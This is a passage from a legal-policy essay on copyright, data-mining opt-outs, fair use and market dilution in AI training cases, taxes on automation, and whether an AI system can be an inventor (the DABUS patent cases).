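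The usual justification is that owners should be able to sell licences for a valuable new use of their work. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) calls this a trade-off, since easier access to training data leaves less for the people who own it. Biga considers the opt-out a reasonable compromise and points out that owners can still sue if a model's output infringes. But neither point explains why the start-up should have to pay when it uses software but not when it hires readers to extract the same information from the reviews.

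A better explanation is that hardly anyone hires people to read two million reviews. Automation is therefore a fairly accurate proxy for reading on a scale at which an owner could realistically sell a licence, and the start-up knows whether its reading is automated. A volume limit would be as easy to evade here as it is for phone calls, because the start-up could divide the work among many scrapers (programs that collect web pages).

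Requiring developers to ask first would be much harsher than an opt-out. LAION, a German non-profit association, built a dataset of 5.85 billion images with descriptions. Asking permission for each image, at one minute per request, would have taken about 11,000 years. That figure overstates the problem, since one agency may own millions of images, but many owners are impossible to find. An opt-out puts the burden on owners, who must act to keep rights they would otherwise have had. They also can't remove their work from models already trained on it.

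Some politicians think this should be reversed. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to urge new rules to protect creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026).

### What counts as a refusal

Under Article 4, owners must reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online. Many websites use robots.txt, a file that lists the bots the owner wants to keep out. Others use a plain-language sentence in their terms of use.

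LAION's dataset included an image by Robert Kneschke, a German photographer. LAION had downloaded it from a stock photo agency in 2021 to check whether the image's description was accurate. The agency's terms prohibited visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site. Kneschke sued, and in 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that a notice like this would be enough to opt out.

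The appeal court disagreed in December 2025. Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) explains that software must be able to interpret a refusal, and Kneschke hadn't shown that software could do this in 2021. The notice also didn't mention data mining, so a program would have had to work out that the ban on bots covered data mining. The court left open whether Article 4 covers the later training of generative models.

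Kneschke would have lost even with a valid opt-out, because both courts also held that LAION could use the exception for scientific research, which owners can't opt out of. Companies can use LAION's dataset too, but it contains links to the images rather than the images, so a company has to download each image again and needs its own legal basis for doing so. *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* lists a further appeal as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

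In October 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled against publishers who had sued HowardsHome, a service that sent its customers headlines and short extracts from the news. The publishers' machine-readable robots.txt files refused access to several well-known AI bots but didn't name the one HowardsHome used, and the court found no valid reservation against it. Wolters Kluwer's *DPG Media et al vs. HowardsHome* takes the ruling to mean that a publisher must identify everyone it wants to exclude, and doubts that this is practical. CMS's *DPG Media B.V., Mediahuis Nederland B.V., Mediahuis NRC B.V. v Knowledge Exchange* describes a narrower ruling, that the publishers hadn't provided enough evidence of an express reservation once HowardsHome disputed it.

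The narrower reading is more sensible, because no publisher can list bots that don't exist yet. A publisher can use robots.txt to exclude all bots except those it names, but this also keeps out any new search engine until the publisher adds it to the list.

A Danish case involved the same argument as Kneschke's. A court there accepted a notice in a website's data policy in October 2025, but the Eastern High Court reversed that decision in May 2026. According to *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*, the processes that scrapers typically use must be able to recognise a refusal and leave the content alone. A further appeal is pending.

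Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) doubts that the Hamburg court would rule the same way about copying done in 2025, because language models can now understand a plain sentence in a website's terms. The Danish test may be less favourable to owners, since it depends on what scrapers typically do, not on what the best software could do. It could also give developers a reason to keep their scrapers simple.

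Gauci (2025), in *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code*, worries that a strict rule favours large publishers, which can afford to encode their refusals. He would require a machine-readable refusal on the open web but accept a plain-language one where a site controls access. But editing robots.txt is easy for anyone who runs a website, so the rule mainly hurts people who don't. Kneschke's picture was on the agency's site, so he depended on the agency to refuse for him, and a short-story writer published in ten online magazines depends on ten editors to do the same.

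### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act makes it harder for developers to ignore opt-outs. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have had to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must use state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect the reservations that owners make under Article 4. These developers, at least, have less incentive to keep their scrapers simple.

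The Act's preamble extends this duty to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it did the training. Copyright normally applies only where someone makes the copy, so this extension is meant to cover a developer that trained its model in Singapore, for example. It is uncertain whether this can give copyright owners much protection, because the Act doesn't make a lawful copy in Singapore an infringement.

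To comply, developers need to know which signals count. The European Commission opened a consultation in December 2025 and plans to publish a list of agreed protocols and review it at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. As of 19 October 2026 there was still no agreed standard, which Creative Commons, a publisher of free licences for sharing creative work, criticises in *Key Issues* (2026). It would also like the EU to set up a register of opt-outs. A register would help Kneschke because he could opt a picture out once, wherever it appeared.

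Robots.txt may also come to have some effect in privacy law. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, reports on draft guidelines from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. The guidelines advise developers to collect less personal data by skipping sites that use robots.txt to block scraping.

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Commission's template, they must name large public datasets and, for scraped material, list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Small firms may list fewer domains. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

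Novelists don't have to publish a list of the books they have read, but the duty makes sense for developers because owners can't enforce an opt-out without knowing whether someone ignored it. The summary gives owners only a rough idea of this. A newspaper may find its domain on the list, but a photographer can't tell whether a developer copied a particular picture, and a small blog probably won't appear at all. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to the British Parliament, Phelan asks for enough detail for creators to identify their own works. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice. A complete list for a dataset as large as LAION's would run to billions of entries, so a search tool would be more useful than a longer document.

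### Like Company v Google

The EU's highest court now has its first case about generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a free, ad-funded news site about Lake Balaton. In 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article.

Gemini described a special pool measuring 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, with a capacity of 1,000 cubic metres, although a pool of that size would hold 1,875. None of Gemini's details were in the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). Like Company sued under a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications. The publisher alleges that Google used its articles both to train Gemini's models and to answer questions.

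Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, published his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thinks the court should not answer the questions about training. There is no evidence that Google trained its models on these articles, and in his view training isn't an "online use" of a press publication anyway.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considers that training involves copying, but that the data mining exception generally permits it. He warns that some of his views on training are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. If the judges agree with him, European publishers who want to keep their work out of training would have to opt out.

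In 2025, a Munich court read the exception more narrowly in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, the judges thought the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model. The law doesn't treat a singer who has memorised a thousand songs as having copied them. It seems reasonable to treat a model differently, because a developer can duplicate it and let millions of people extract the lyrics, whereas a singer can give only a limited number of concerts.

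Szpunar treats live retrieval separately from training. Gemini can fetch articles from the web when a user asks about the news. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), this may infringe a publisher's right if the chatbot gets around an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such copying was inherent in its business model or if it hadn't taken credible measures to prevent it.

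The rule about answers treats humans and machines almost equally. A website whose human writers paraphrased Like Company's articles that closely could infringe the same right, and both the writers and Gemini may repeat the facts. The rule about access also treats them equally when the barrier is a paywall, since people may not get around paywalls either. It applies only to machines when the barrier is a block on bots, which a human visitor would never encounter.

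Google also argued that a publisher that leaves its articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to their use. Szpunar rejected this, noting that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in search.

His opinion doesn't bind the judges. They began deliberating in November and hadn't given judgment by early December 2026.

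Before Szpunar wrote anything, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) objected in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that the Hungarian court's questions confuse a chatbot with a language model and a search engine, and training with the display of answers. Szpunar avoids the second mistake. Mezei and colleagues also fear that a rash decision would push Europe into an economy of licences, in which large foreign companies offer AI as a service and creators may still not get a fair share. This is a good reason to be cautious about making training depend on permission, because the restaurant start-up can't afford the many newspaper licences that Google can.

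Competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion's economics in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Schrepel counts 34 claims about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important claim is that publishers are in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their news. Schrepel replies that bargaining power depends on what each side can do without a deal. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing the search engine that brings most of its readers, while Google can use another newspaper's article to answer questions.

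Schrepel is right that this is hard to reconcile with Szpunar's remark about bots. The problem may be smaller for Gemini than he suggests, because since 2023 Google has offered a robots.txt setting that keeps a site's content out of Gemini's training without, it says, affecting search. Publishers have worried more about the AI answers inside Google's search engine. Google now has an opt-out for those too, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, reports that the Commission asked publishers in the summer of 2026 whether it was useful. If refusing harms publishers too much, the better remedy is to make Google separate search from AI, because a broader copyright would also bind developers that have no search engine to use as leverage.

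### When the law prefers a machine reader

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, argued in *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016) that American courts had been more lenient towards machines than towards people. The United States has no general data mining exception, so developers there rely on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing four factors, including harm to the work's market.

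In the 1980s a chemist at the oil company Texaco photocopied eight articles from a scientific journal, mostly to keep in his files. A federal appeals court held in 1994 that this wasn't fair use. In 2015 the same court allowed Google to scan more than 20 million books without permission so that people could search them and see short extracts. Another appeals court had ruled in 2009 that the plagiarism checker Turnitin could store students' entire essays over their objections, because the service compared the essays with others and didn't use them for what they expressed.

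Chemists read articles for their content, which is what publishers sell. A copy that only a program reads normally takes no sale away from anyone, so courts had a sensible reason to treat the two differently. Grimmelmann worried that if copying is free as long as no human reads the result, the law encourages companies to build machines that read everything, while people still have to pay.

European law has the same bias. Under Article 4, the start-up may copy two million reviews for its software if nobody has opted out. If it copied them for its staff to read, the exception wouldn't apply, and it would probably need a licence. So although human readers are better off than machines when no copying is necessary, machines are often better off when it is.

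The reason for this leniency is weaker for generative AI than for a search index. A model trained on a million articles can write another article, whereas Turnitin never wrote essays that students could submit in place of their own. American judges now have to decide whether training a generative model is still fair use.

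## Market substitution: learning from works and competing with them

A crime writer who learned plotting from Agatha Christie owes Christie's estate nothing when she publishes her own murder mystery, even if people buy it instead of one of Christie's. Copyright protects the expression in a novel, such as its wording, but not its ideas, genre or technique. Developers of generative AI ask why a model should not be allowed to do the same, learning from millions of books and then helping users write new ones.

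One answer is that the developer copied the books, while the crime writer only read them. But fair use excuses some copying, so this difference doesn't settle who should win. The harder question is whether a judge should hold it against the developer that the model's output takes sales from older works, when no judge would hold lost sales against the crime writer.

### The four factors

US judges deciding on fair use consider why the defendant copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much the defendant took, and how the copying affects the work's market. A commercial purpose counts against the defendant, while a "transformative" use, which gives the copy a new purpose or character, counts in the defendant's favour. Novels get more protection than factual works. Copying a whole book usually counts against the defendant, though Google's book search was an exception.

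The statute describes the fourth factor as the effect on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". Judges also ask what would happen if many people did what the defendant did. A teacher who photocopies a workbook for 30 pupils costs its publisher at most 30 sales, but if every teacher did it, the publisher would have little reason to print the book. The market also includes adaptations, such as films and translations, and licences that owners already sell or would probably start selling. In the Texaco case, publishers already sold licences to photocopy articles, so the court counted the lost fees as market harm.

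In a 1994 case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court explained that a parody might destroy demand for the original, as a savage review can, without doing any harm that copyright recognises. The harm has to come from people using the copy in place of the original. It is less clear whether a loss counts when people choose a new work that doesn't itself infringe, but that nobody could have produced so cheaply without copying existing works. Two federal judges in San Francisco gave opposite answers in the same week of June 2025.

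### Bartz and Kadrey

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a permanent library and trained its models on some of them.

Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought, since each scan replaced a paper copy, but held that it had no right to build its library from pirated books. The authors argued that Claude would produce a mass of competing books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to "an explosion of competing works", which he said is not the kind of competition that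 copyright prevents.

The authors didn't allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy of their books, and Alsup noted that they would have had a different case if it had. His ruling therefore doesn't protect a developer whose model reproduces the works it was trained on.

Damages for the pirated library could have ruined Anthropic. US law sets them at no less than $750 for most infringed works, and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. For the roughly 482,000 books that qualified, the total would be between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The first payments, which cover about 70% of each award, were expected in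 the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website.

Alsup allowed the AI training, and Anthropic is paying this settlement for the piracy. A student who downloads pirated novels to learn how to write also infringes copyright, so the most expensive part of the case involved a rule that applies to people and machines alike.

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* for using their books to train Llama, its family of language models. Meta had downloaded the books from pirate libraries after giving up on negotiating licences. Even when an expert tried to make Llama reproduce the books, it produced no more than about 50 words of any of them.

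Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt". Teaching children to write doesn't give one person the ability to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. Chhabria thought this "market dilution" could often defeat a fair use defence. He expected it to affect some books more than others. Robert Caro's celebrated biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep selling, but a flood of generated biographies could hurt lesser-known books about Johnson.

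Meta won anyway, because the 13 authors suing it had barely raised dilution and had no meaningful evidence of it. Meta's expert had found no sign that Llama reduced their sales. Chhabria wrote that these authors had "made the wrong arguments" and that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful. His decision binds only those 13 authors. Since he didn't need the dilution theory to reach his result, other judges can easily decline to follow it.

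Chhabria is right that the schoolroom comparison leaves out speed and cost. But dilution is harder to prove than it sounds. Suppose competition from AI-written thrillers reduces an author's yearly sales from 10,000 copies to 7,000. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have taken 2,000 of those sales anyway, unlicensed copying accounts for only the other 1,000. The copying of her own books accounts for almost none of them, because a model trained on millions of other books would write much the same thrillers. A judge can avoid the problem of isolating her books by considering the effect of widespread copying, as with the photocopied workbook, but someone would still have to estimate how well the lawfully trained model would have written.

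### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first ruling on AI training by a US appeals court came on 29 September 2026, in a case about a much simpler system. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Nobody owns copyright in the opinions, and Ross had about ten million of them, but its program still had to learn which passages answered which questions.

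Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, which the drafters labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". They based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its research service, Westlaw. They most often gave the "great" label to the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

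The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that 2,243 of these headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. According to the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross competed openly with Westlaw. Ross's advertisements compared the two services, its executives hoped that customers would use Ross instead, and some law firms switched. Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only for training and never displayed them. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court considered training an "intermediate step" towards a rival product and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

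Montgomery-Reeves called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross therefore couldn't win by appealing to the future of AI, and Thomson Reuters didn't need a special rule about machines. The human-comparison test gives the same result. If Ross had sold a printed guide to court opinions and its staff had copied Westlaw's headnotes into it, Ross would very probably have lost. People did the copying here too, since LegalEase's drafters turned the headnotes into questions before any program read them. If they had studied the law and written the questions in their own words, Thomson Reuters would have had a much weaker case, even though the search engine would have been just as strong a competitor.

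In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a non-profit that speaks for authors who want their work to reach many readers, objects that the court got "merger" wrong and did fair use a disservice. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the underlying idea, because protecting the words would then give someone control of the idea. The objection has some force for headnotes, which must state a legal point accurately in a few lines and whose editors generally follow the court's language. But the trial judge had picked out the 2,243 headnotes where Ross's question closely matched the headnote and differed clearly from the opinion, so those points, at least, could evidently be expressed in more than one way.

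The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, draws a wider lesson from the case in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). The best support for this view is the court's refusal to judge training separately from the product it serves. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) similarly concludes that the court cared about what the model was for. That reasoning gives cause for worry to a company that trains a music generator on songs so that customers can make substitutes for licensed ones.

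A general-purpose chatbot is less like Ross's engine, since most people don't use one as a replacement for any particular book. The court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's engine didn't generate text, so it couldn't have flooded the market with new headnotes. The same court had been friendlier to a defendant in April 2026, when it found that the website UpCodes had made transformative use of copyrighted technical standards. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thought that ruling might help developers, though perhaps not as easily as they would like.

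Ross shut down its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. By early November 2026, it had asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every step (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

### Three kinds of loss

Copyright owners often present several kinds of market harm together. In a brief to the Third Circuit, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity, the Writers Guild of America West and others accused Ross of direct substitution, of destroying licensing markets and of dilution. Only the dilution claim treats a machine worse than a human rival, so it helps to consider the three separately.

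| What the owner loses | If a person copied the work | If an AI developer copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, because copied expression replaces the original | Counts | Counts |
| A licence fee | Counts if there is a real market for such licences | Same test, but judges disagree about training |
| Sales, because new works that infringe nothing crowd the market | Doesn't normally count | Counts for Chhabria, but not for Alsup |

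A chatbot would cause the first kind of loss if it recited a novel to people who would otherwise have bought it. A website that posted the novel would cause the same loss, and its owner would be liable whether a person or a program had typed it out. How much of a book a model can recite varies widely from book to book. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with passages of 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They found that 42% of the first Harry Potter book was in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. The figure for a novel by Richard Kadrey was 0.13%. A famous author may therefore have a good claim about copied expression even when an obscure author has none.

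Claims for lost licence fees have a circularity problem, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count fees for training, while Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in Ross, did count harm to a potential market for training data. At the appeal hearing, Thomson Reuters also claimed harm to its exclusive use of its own content for AI training, according to Baker Botts. The market is no longer hypothetical, since in 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year training licence.

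This rule applies to people too. In the Texaco case, the court held that a chemist's photocopying of journal articles was not fair use. The rule burdens machines more because they can't read without copying, but a data mining exception can remove that burden.

Dilution is different because the competing works are lawful. Suppose the crime writer had illegally photocopied 200 library thrillers to study their plots. A court could make her pay for the photocopies, but it probably wouldn't make her pay for the sales that other authors lost to her own bestseller. It also doesn't matter how fast or cheaply she works. In the early twentieth century the Stratemeyer Syndicate, which created the Hardy Boys and Nancy Drew, hired ghostwriters to turn outlines into hundreds of children's books, and rival authors had no claim against it for publishing so many.

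The strongest defence of the dilution theory is that authors could tolerate such competition because writing was slow. Even a syndicate had to pay somebody for every book. If that cost almost disappears, a rule that once left authors enough income to keep writing may no longer do so. Justice Alito made the same kind of argument about the cost of following a car. The argument is respectable, but it depends on what is happening to authors and their readers.

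### Fair learning

Lemley and Casey (2021), in *Fair Learning*, argue that copying should generally be fair, no matter who is learning, if its purpose is to learn the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect. For example, a company that trains a self-driving car on photographs of stop signs is interested in what a stop sign looks like, not the photographer's lighting. They also argue that nobody could realistically license millions of works from thousands of owners, so requiring permission would often stop the use without getting anyone paid.

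Lemley and Casey see a weaker case for fair use when the developer wants the expression itself, for example when it trains a system on a singer's songs to produce similar ones. Their principle is attractive because it depends on what the copier wants from the work, so it can apply to people too. The Texaco chemist, who wanted the facts in the articles, could have relied on it.

But it is difficult to apply to a language model that writes fiction. The model learns grammar, facts and genre conventions, which nobody owns, but it learns them from exact sequences of words and memorizes some of those sequences. A developer can say its purpose was to learn how thrillers work, and an author can reply that the developer wanted well-written sentences and took hers; both would be telling the truth. The licensing argument has also weakened since 2021, because developers have bought many licences from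 publishers, though not from everyone.

The US Copyright Office rejected the comparison with human learning in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. It said that fair use doesn't excuse everything people do to learn, so a student can't copy a whole library for her education. It added that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while developers make perfect copies and models work much faster than people. The Office endorsed market dilution as a type of harm under the fourth fair use factor, though it admitted that this was "uncharted territory". It expected, for example, that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training.

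The point about the student is correct, but it supports only the symmetrical rules in the table. The law lets her read the whole library and then put its authors out of business, as long as she doesn't copy the books. The Office needs its point about speed and scale to justify treating the developer differently, and it supported that point mostly with predictions.

### Are people choosing the machine's work?

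Better evidence has since appeared. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had three AI models and writers from master's programmes in creative writing imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. 159 readers, some of them expert writers, compared pairs of passages without knowing the source of each.

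When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The result reversed when they fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on one author's complete works at a time. The experts then preferred the AI text for both its quality (odds ratio 1.87, where 1 means no preference) and its resemblance to the author's style (odds ratio 8.16). Fine-tuning a model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, which the researchers estimated was 99.7% less than a professional writer would typically charge.

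This is strong evidence that copying an author's books can help a machine to compete with that author. But the readers bought nothing and judged only short passages, which do not show whether a model can sustain a plot for 300 pages. The effect of fine-tuning suggests that the clearest threat to an individual author comes from someone who trains a model specifically to imitate her, which is close to the case that Lemley and Casey found hard. A court could treat such training as unfair without deciding that all training is. However, the general-purpose models in the experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may not need the extra training.

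Freelance work gives a better view of how customers spend their money. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied about 1.4 million job posts on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared work that AI could easily do, such as writing and coding, with work that depended more on manual effort. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the first group fell 21% relative to the second. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators arrived.

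These numbers are large, especially since the chatbots of 2023 were far worse than today's. They measure job posts, not incomes, and some clients may have hired freelancers elsewhere. More importantly for copyright, they measure competition from AI in general. A client who stops paying for product descriptions doesn't care whether the model learned from novels, licensed manuals or old encyclopedias, so the job might not come back even if authors win their disputes over training data.

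The evidence that more books are being published is clearer than the evidence that authors are losing sales. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new books released on Amazon roughly tripled after language models became widely available, while the average new book attracted less interest. If most of the additional books hardly sell, they may do little harm to established authors beyond making their books harder to find. In a survey for the University of Cambridge, Collett (2025) found that 39% of 258 published British novelists believed generative AI had already reduced their income. Novelists can see from their royalty statements whether sales fell, but they usually can't tell why, and those who feel threatened by AI may have been more likely to respond.

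Substitution can also occur where no book is sold, when people stop visiting a website. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. Part of the gap may exist because Google shows summaries for simple questions that need no further reading. If a summary takes only facts from a website, a librarian who gave the same answer would have done nothing wrong.

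Together, these studies make it hard to deny that AI competes with writers and illustrators. They don't yet measure how much of that competition depends on unlicensed copying, and the dilution theory needs that measurement. An author could try to provide it in court by comparing models trained with and without books like hers, and Chhabria more or less invited future plaintiffs to do so.

### Taxing work and taxing machines

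A freelancer who loses a client to a chatbot may care more about her income than about copyright, and tax law can make that loss more likely. If a US company employs an illustrator for $60,000 a year, it also owes 7.65% in payroll taxes, or $4,590, so she costs $64,590 before benefits. Software that does the same work for $62,000 would save the company $2,590, even though it costs $2,000 more than her wage. The company can generally deduct both the wage and the software from taxable profits, so the payroll tax is what makes the software cheaper.

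The overall gap between taxes on labour and taxes on equipment and software is bigger than this. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the effective tax rate on labour was between 25.5% and 33.5%, including what employees pay. They put the rate on equipment and software at about 10% for much of the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. In 2025 Congress permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the first year.

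*Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (Abbott and Bogenschneider, 2018) sets out several ways to tax workers and machines more equally, including an extra tax on automation, smaller deductions for firms that automate, tax advantages for employing people and a higher corporate tax rate. A tax on automation would require a legal definition of automation. A self-service checkout, a spreadsheet and a chatbot subscription all replace some human work, but a firm could describe almost any of them as a tool for its remaining staff.

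Cutting payroll taxes and raising taxes on profits or capital would avoid that problem, because nobody would have to decide what counts as a robot. Payroll taxes fund pensions and health care for older Americans, so the government would need to replace the lost revenue. Higher taxes on capital could also discourage investments that make workers more productive. Still, a tax system that makes a firm choose the more expensive way of doing a job is wasteful, whatever one thinks about protecting jobs.

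Taxing human and AI work equally won't protect an illustrator's income if the software costs $600. That would require either a legal duty that makes the software more expensive or a payment to her. The law doesn't usually stop people from offering something cheaper just because it will hurt a competitor, and Abbott argues that it shouldn't do so for AI either. Candle makers lost most of their trade to electric light, and few people now think the law should have prevented this.

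Copyright is also a poor way to compensate people who lose work to AI. If a developer paid $100 million a year to license seven million books, each book would earn about $14 a year. The money would go to whoever owned the copyrights, including publishers and authors' heirs. An advertising copywriter who lost $20,000 of work might get nothing, because her clients own what she wrote. Income support or retraining could help her whether or not any model had learned from her writing.

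A better argument for paying authors is that developers built a valuable product partly from the authors' work. The law could recognise that without giving each author a veto. Germany has charged a levy on recording equipment since 1965, because people use it to copy music at home, and distributes the money to creators through collecting societies. A similar levy on generative AI would be a machine-specific duty, but a fairly light one, and a judge would not have to guess how many thrillers people would have sold using a differently trained model.

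Authors may reply that they can enforce a licence in court, whereas a government can withdraw its support whenever it likes. They have a point. From 1962 the United States offered payments and retraining to workers who lost their jobs to imports, but Congress let the main programme lapse in 2022.

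## Inventorship and authorship: rights reserved for people

A novelist can charge a licence fee because she owns the copyright in her novel. If a language model had written the same words on its own, nobody in the United States would own the copyright, and anyone could print copies. Patents, which give exclusive rights to an invention for up to 20 years, also depend on a human creator. In nearly every country whose courts have considered the question, only a human can be an inventor.

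These rules withhold a right rather than impose a duty. People may let a machine invent or paint, and the only consequence is that they may be unable to stop others from copying the result. The rules are still relevant here because the law can treat identical products differently. A recorded call sounds different from a live one, but a container designed by a machine can be identical to one designed by a person. A court that protects only the person's design must base the distinction on something other than the product.

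### A container and a flashing light

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, built an AI system called DABUS ("Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience"). He says it invented a drinks container with a fractal wall and a light that attracts attention by flashing in a new way, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022). He began applying for patents around the world in October 2018. Ryan Abbott helped represent him. The applications were test cases meant to establish that AI systems can invent and that their owners can patent the results.

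Thaler could have avoided the dispute by naming himself as the inventor, but he insisted that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention and that anyone with ordinary skill could have built them from DABUS's output. On the American forms, he replaced the inventor's surname with a statement that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. US law requires a sworn statement from the inventor, so he signed one on DABUS's behalf. He also signed a document transferring DABUS's rights to himself (*Thaler v. Vidal*, Federal Circuit, 2022).

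Nobody checked whether DABUS had done what Thaler claimed. The UK Supreme Court stressed in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that British officials had to take his account as true. The cases are therefore a good test of the law but poor evidence of what AI could do in 2018.

### Arguments from wording

The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals in the United States, based its decision against Thaler on the text of the Patent Act. The Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, and the Supreme Court had already held that this word ordinarily means a human being. The Act also refers to the inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself".

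Thaler replied that the Act lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent. The court answered that the Act uses "whoever" broadly, including for companies, which can infringe patents but can't be inventors. Thaler also argued that patents for AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure. The court called this speculative and said the argument couldn't override the Act's text anyway.

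The British statute defines an inventor only as the "actual deviser" of the invention, so the UK Supreme Court relied more on the statute's complete list of who can receive a patent: the inventor, someone with a better claim (such as the inventor's employer), and anyone who takes over their rights. A machine can't hold rights or pass them on, so Thaler had nothing to take over. He also relied on accession, the doctrine that the owner of a cow owns her calf. The judges rejected the comparison because an invention isn't a physical thing.

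One judge in the court below, Lord Justice Birss, would have let the applications proceed. He agreed that DABUS wasn't an inventor, but thought Thaler had done all that the statute required of an applicant by honestly saying who he believed had devised the inventions.

Both courts were probably right about their statutes, but neither explained why the law should treat machines this way. The Federal Circuit said it did not need to consider the nature of invention, and the UK Supreme Court said it was not deciding whether AI-generated advances should be patentable. The people who wrote these laws assumed that inventors were human, much as those who wrote California's traffic rules assumed that cars had drivers. If a legislature changed a few words, most of the courts' reasoning would no longer apply.

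German law comes closer to an argument of principle. It gives inventors a personal right to recognition, sometimes called the "inventor's honour", as well as a right to the patent. A machine has no honour to protect, so there is good reason not to name DABUS on a certificate, but that doesn't explain why Thaler should go without a patent.

### How Germany found an inventor

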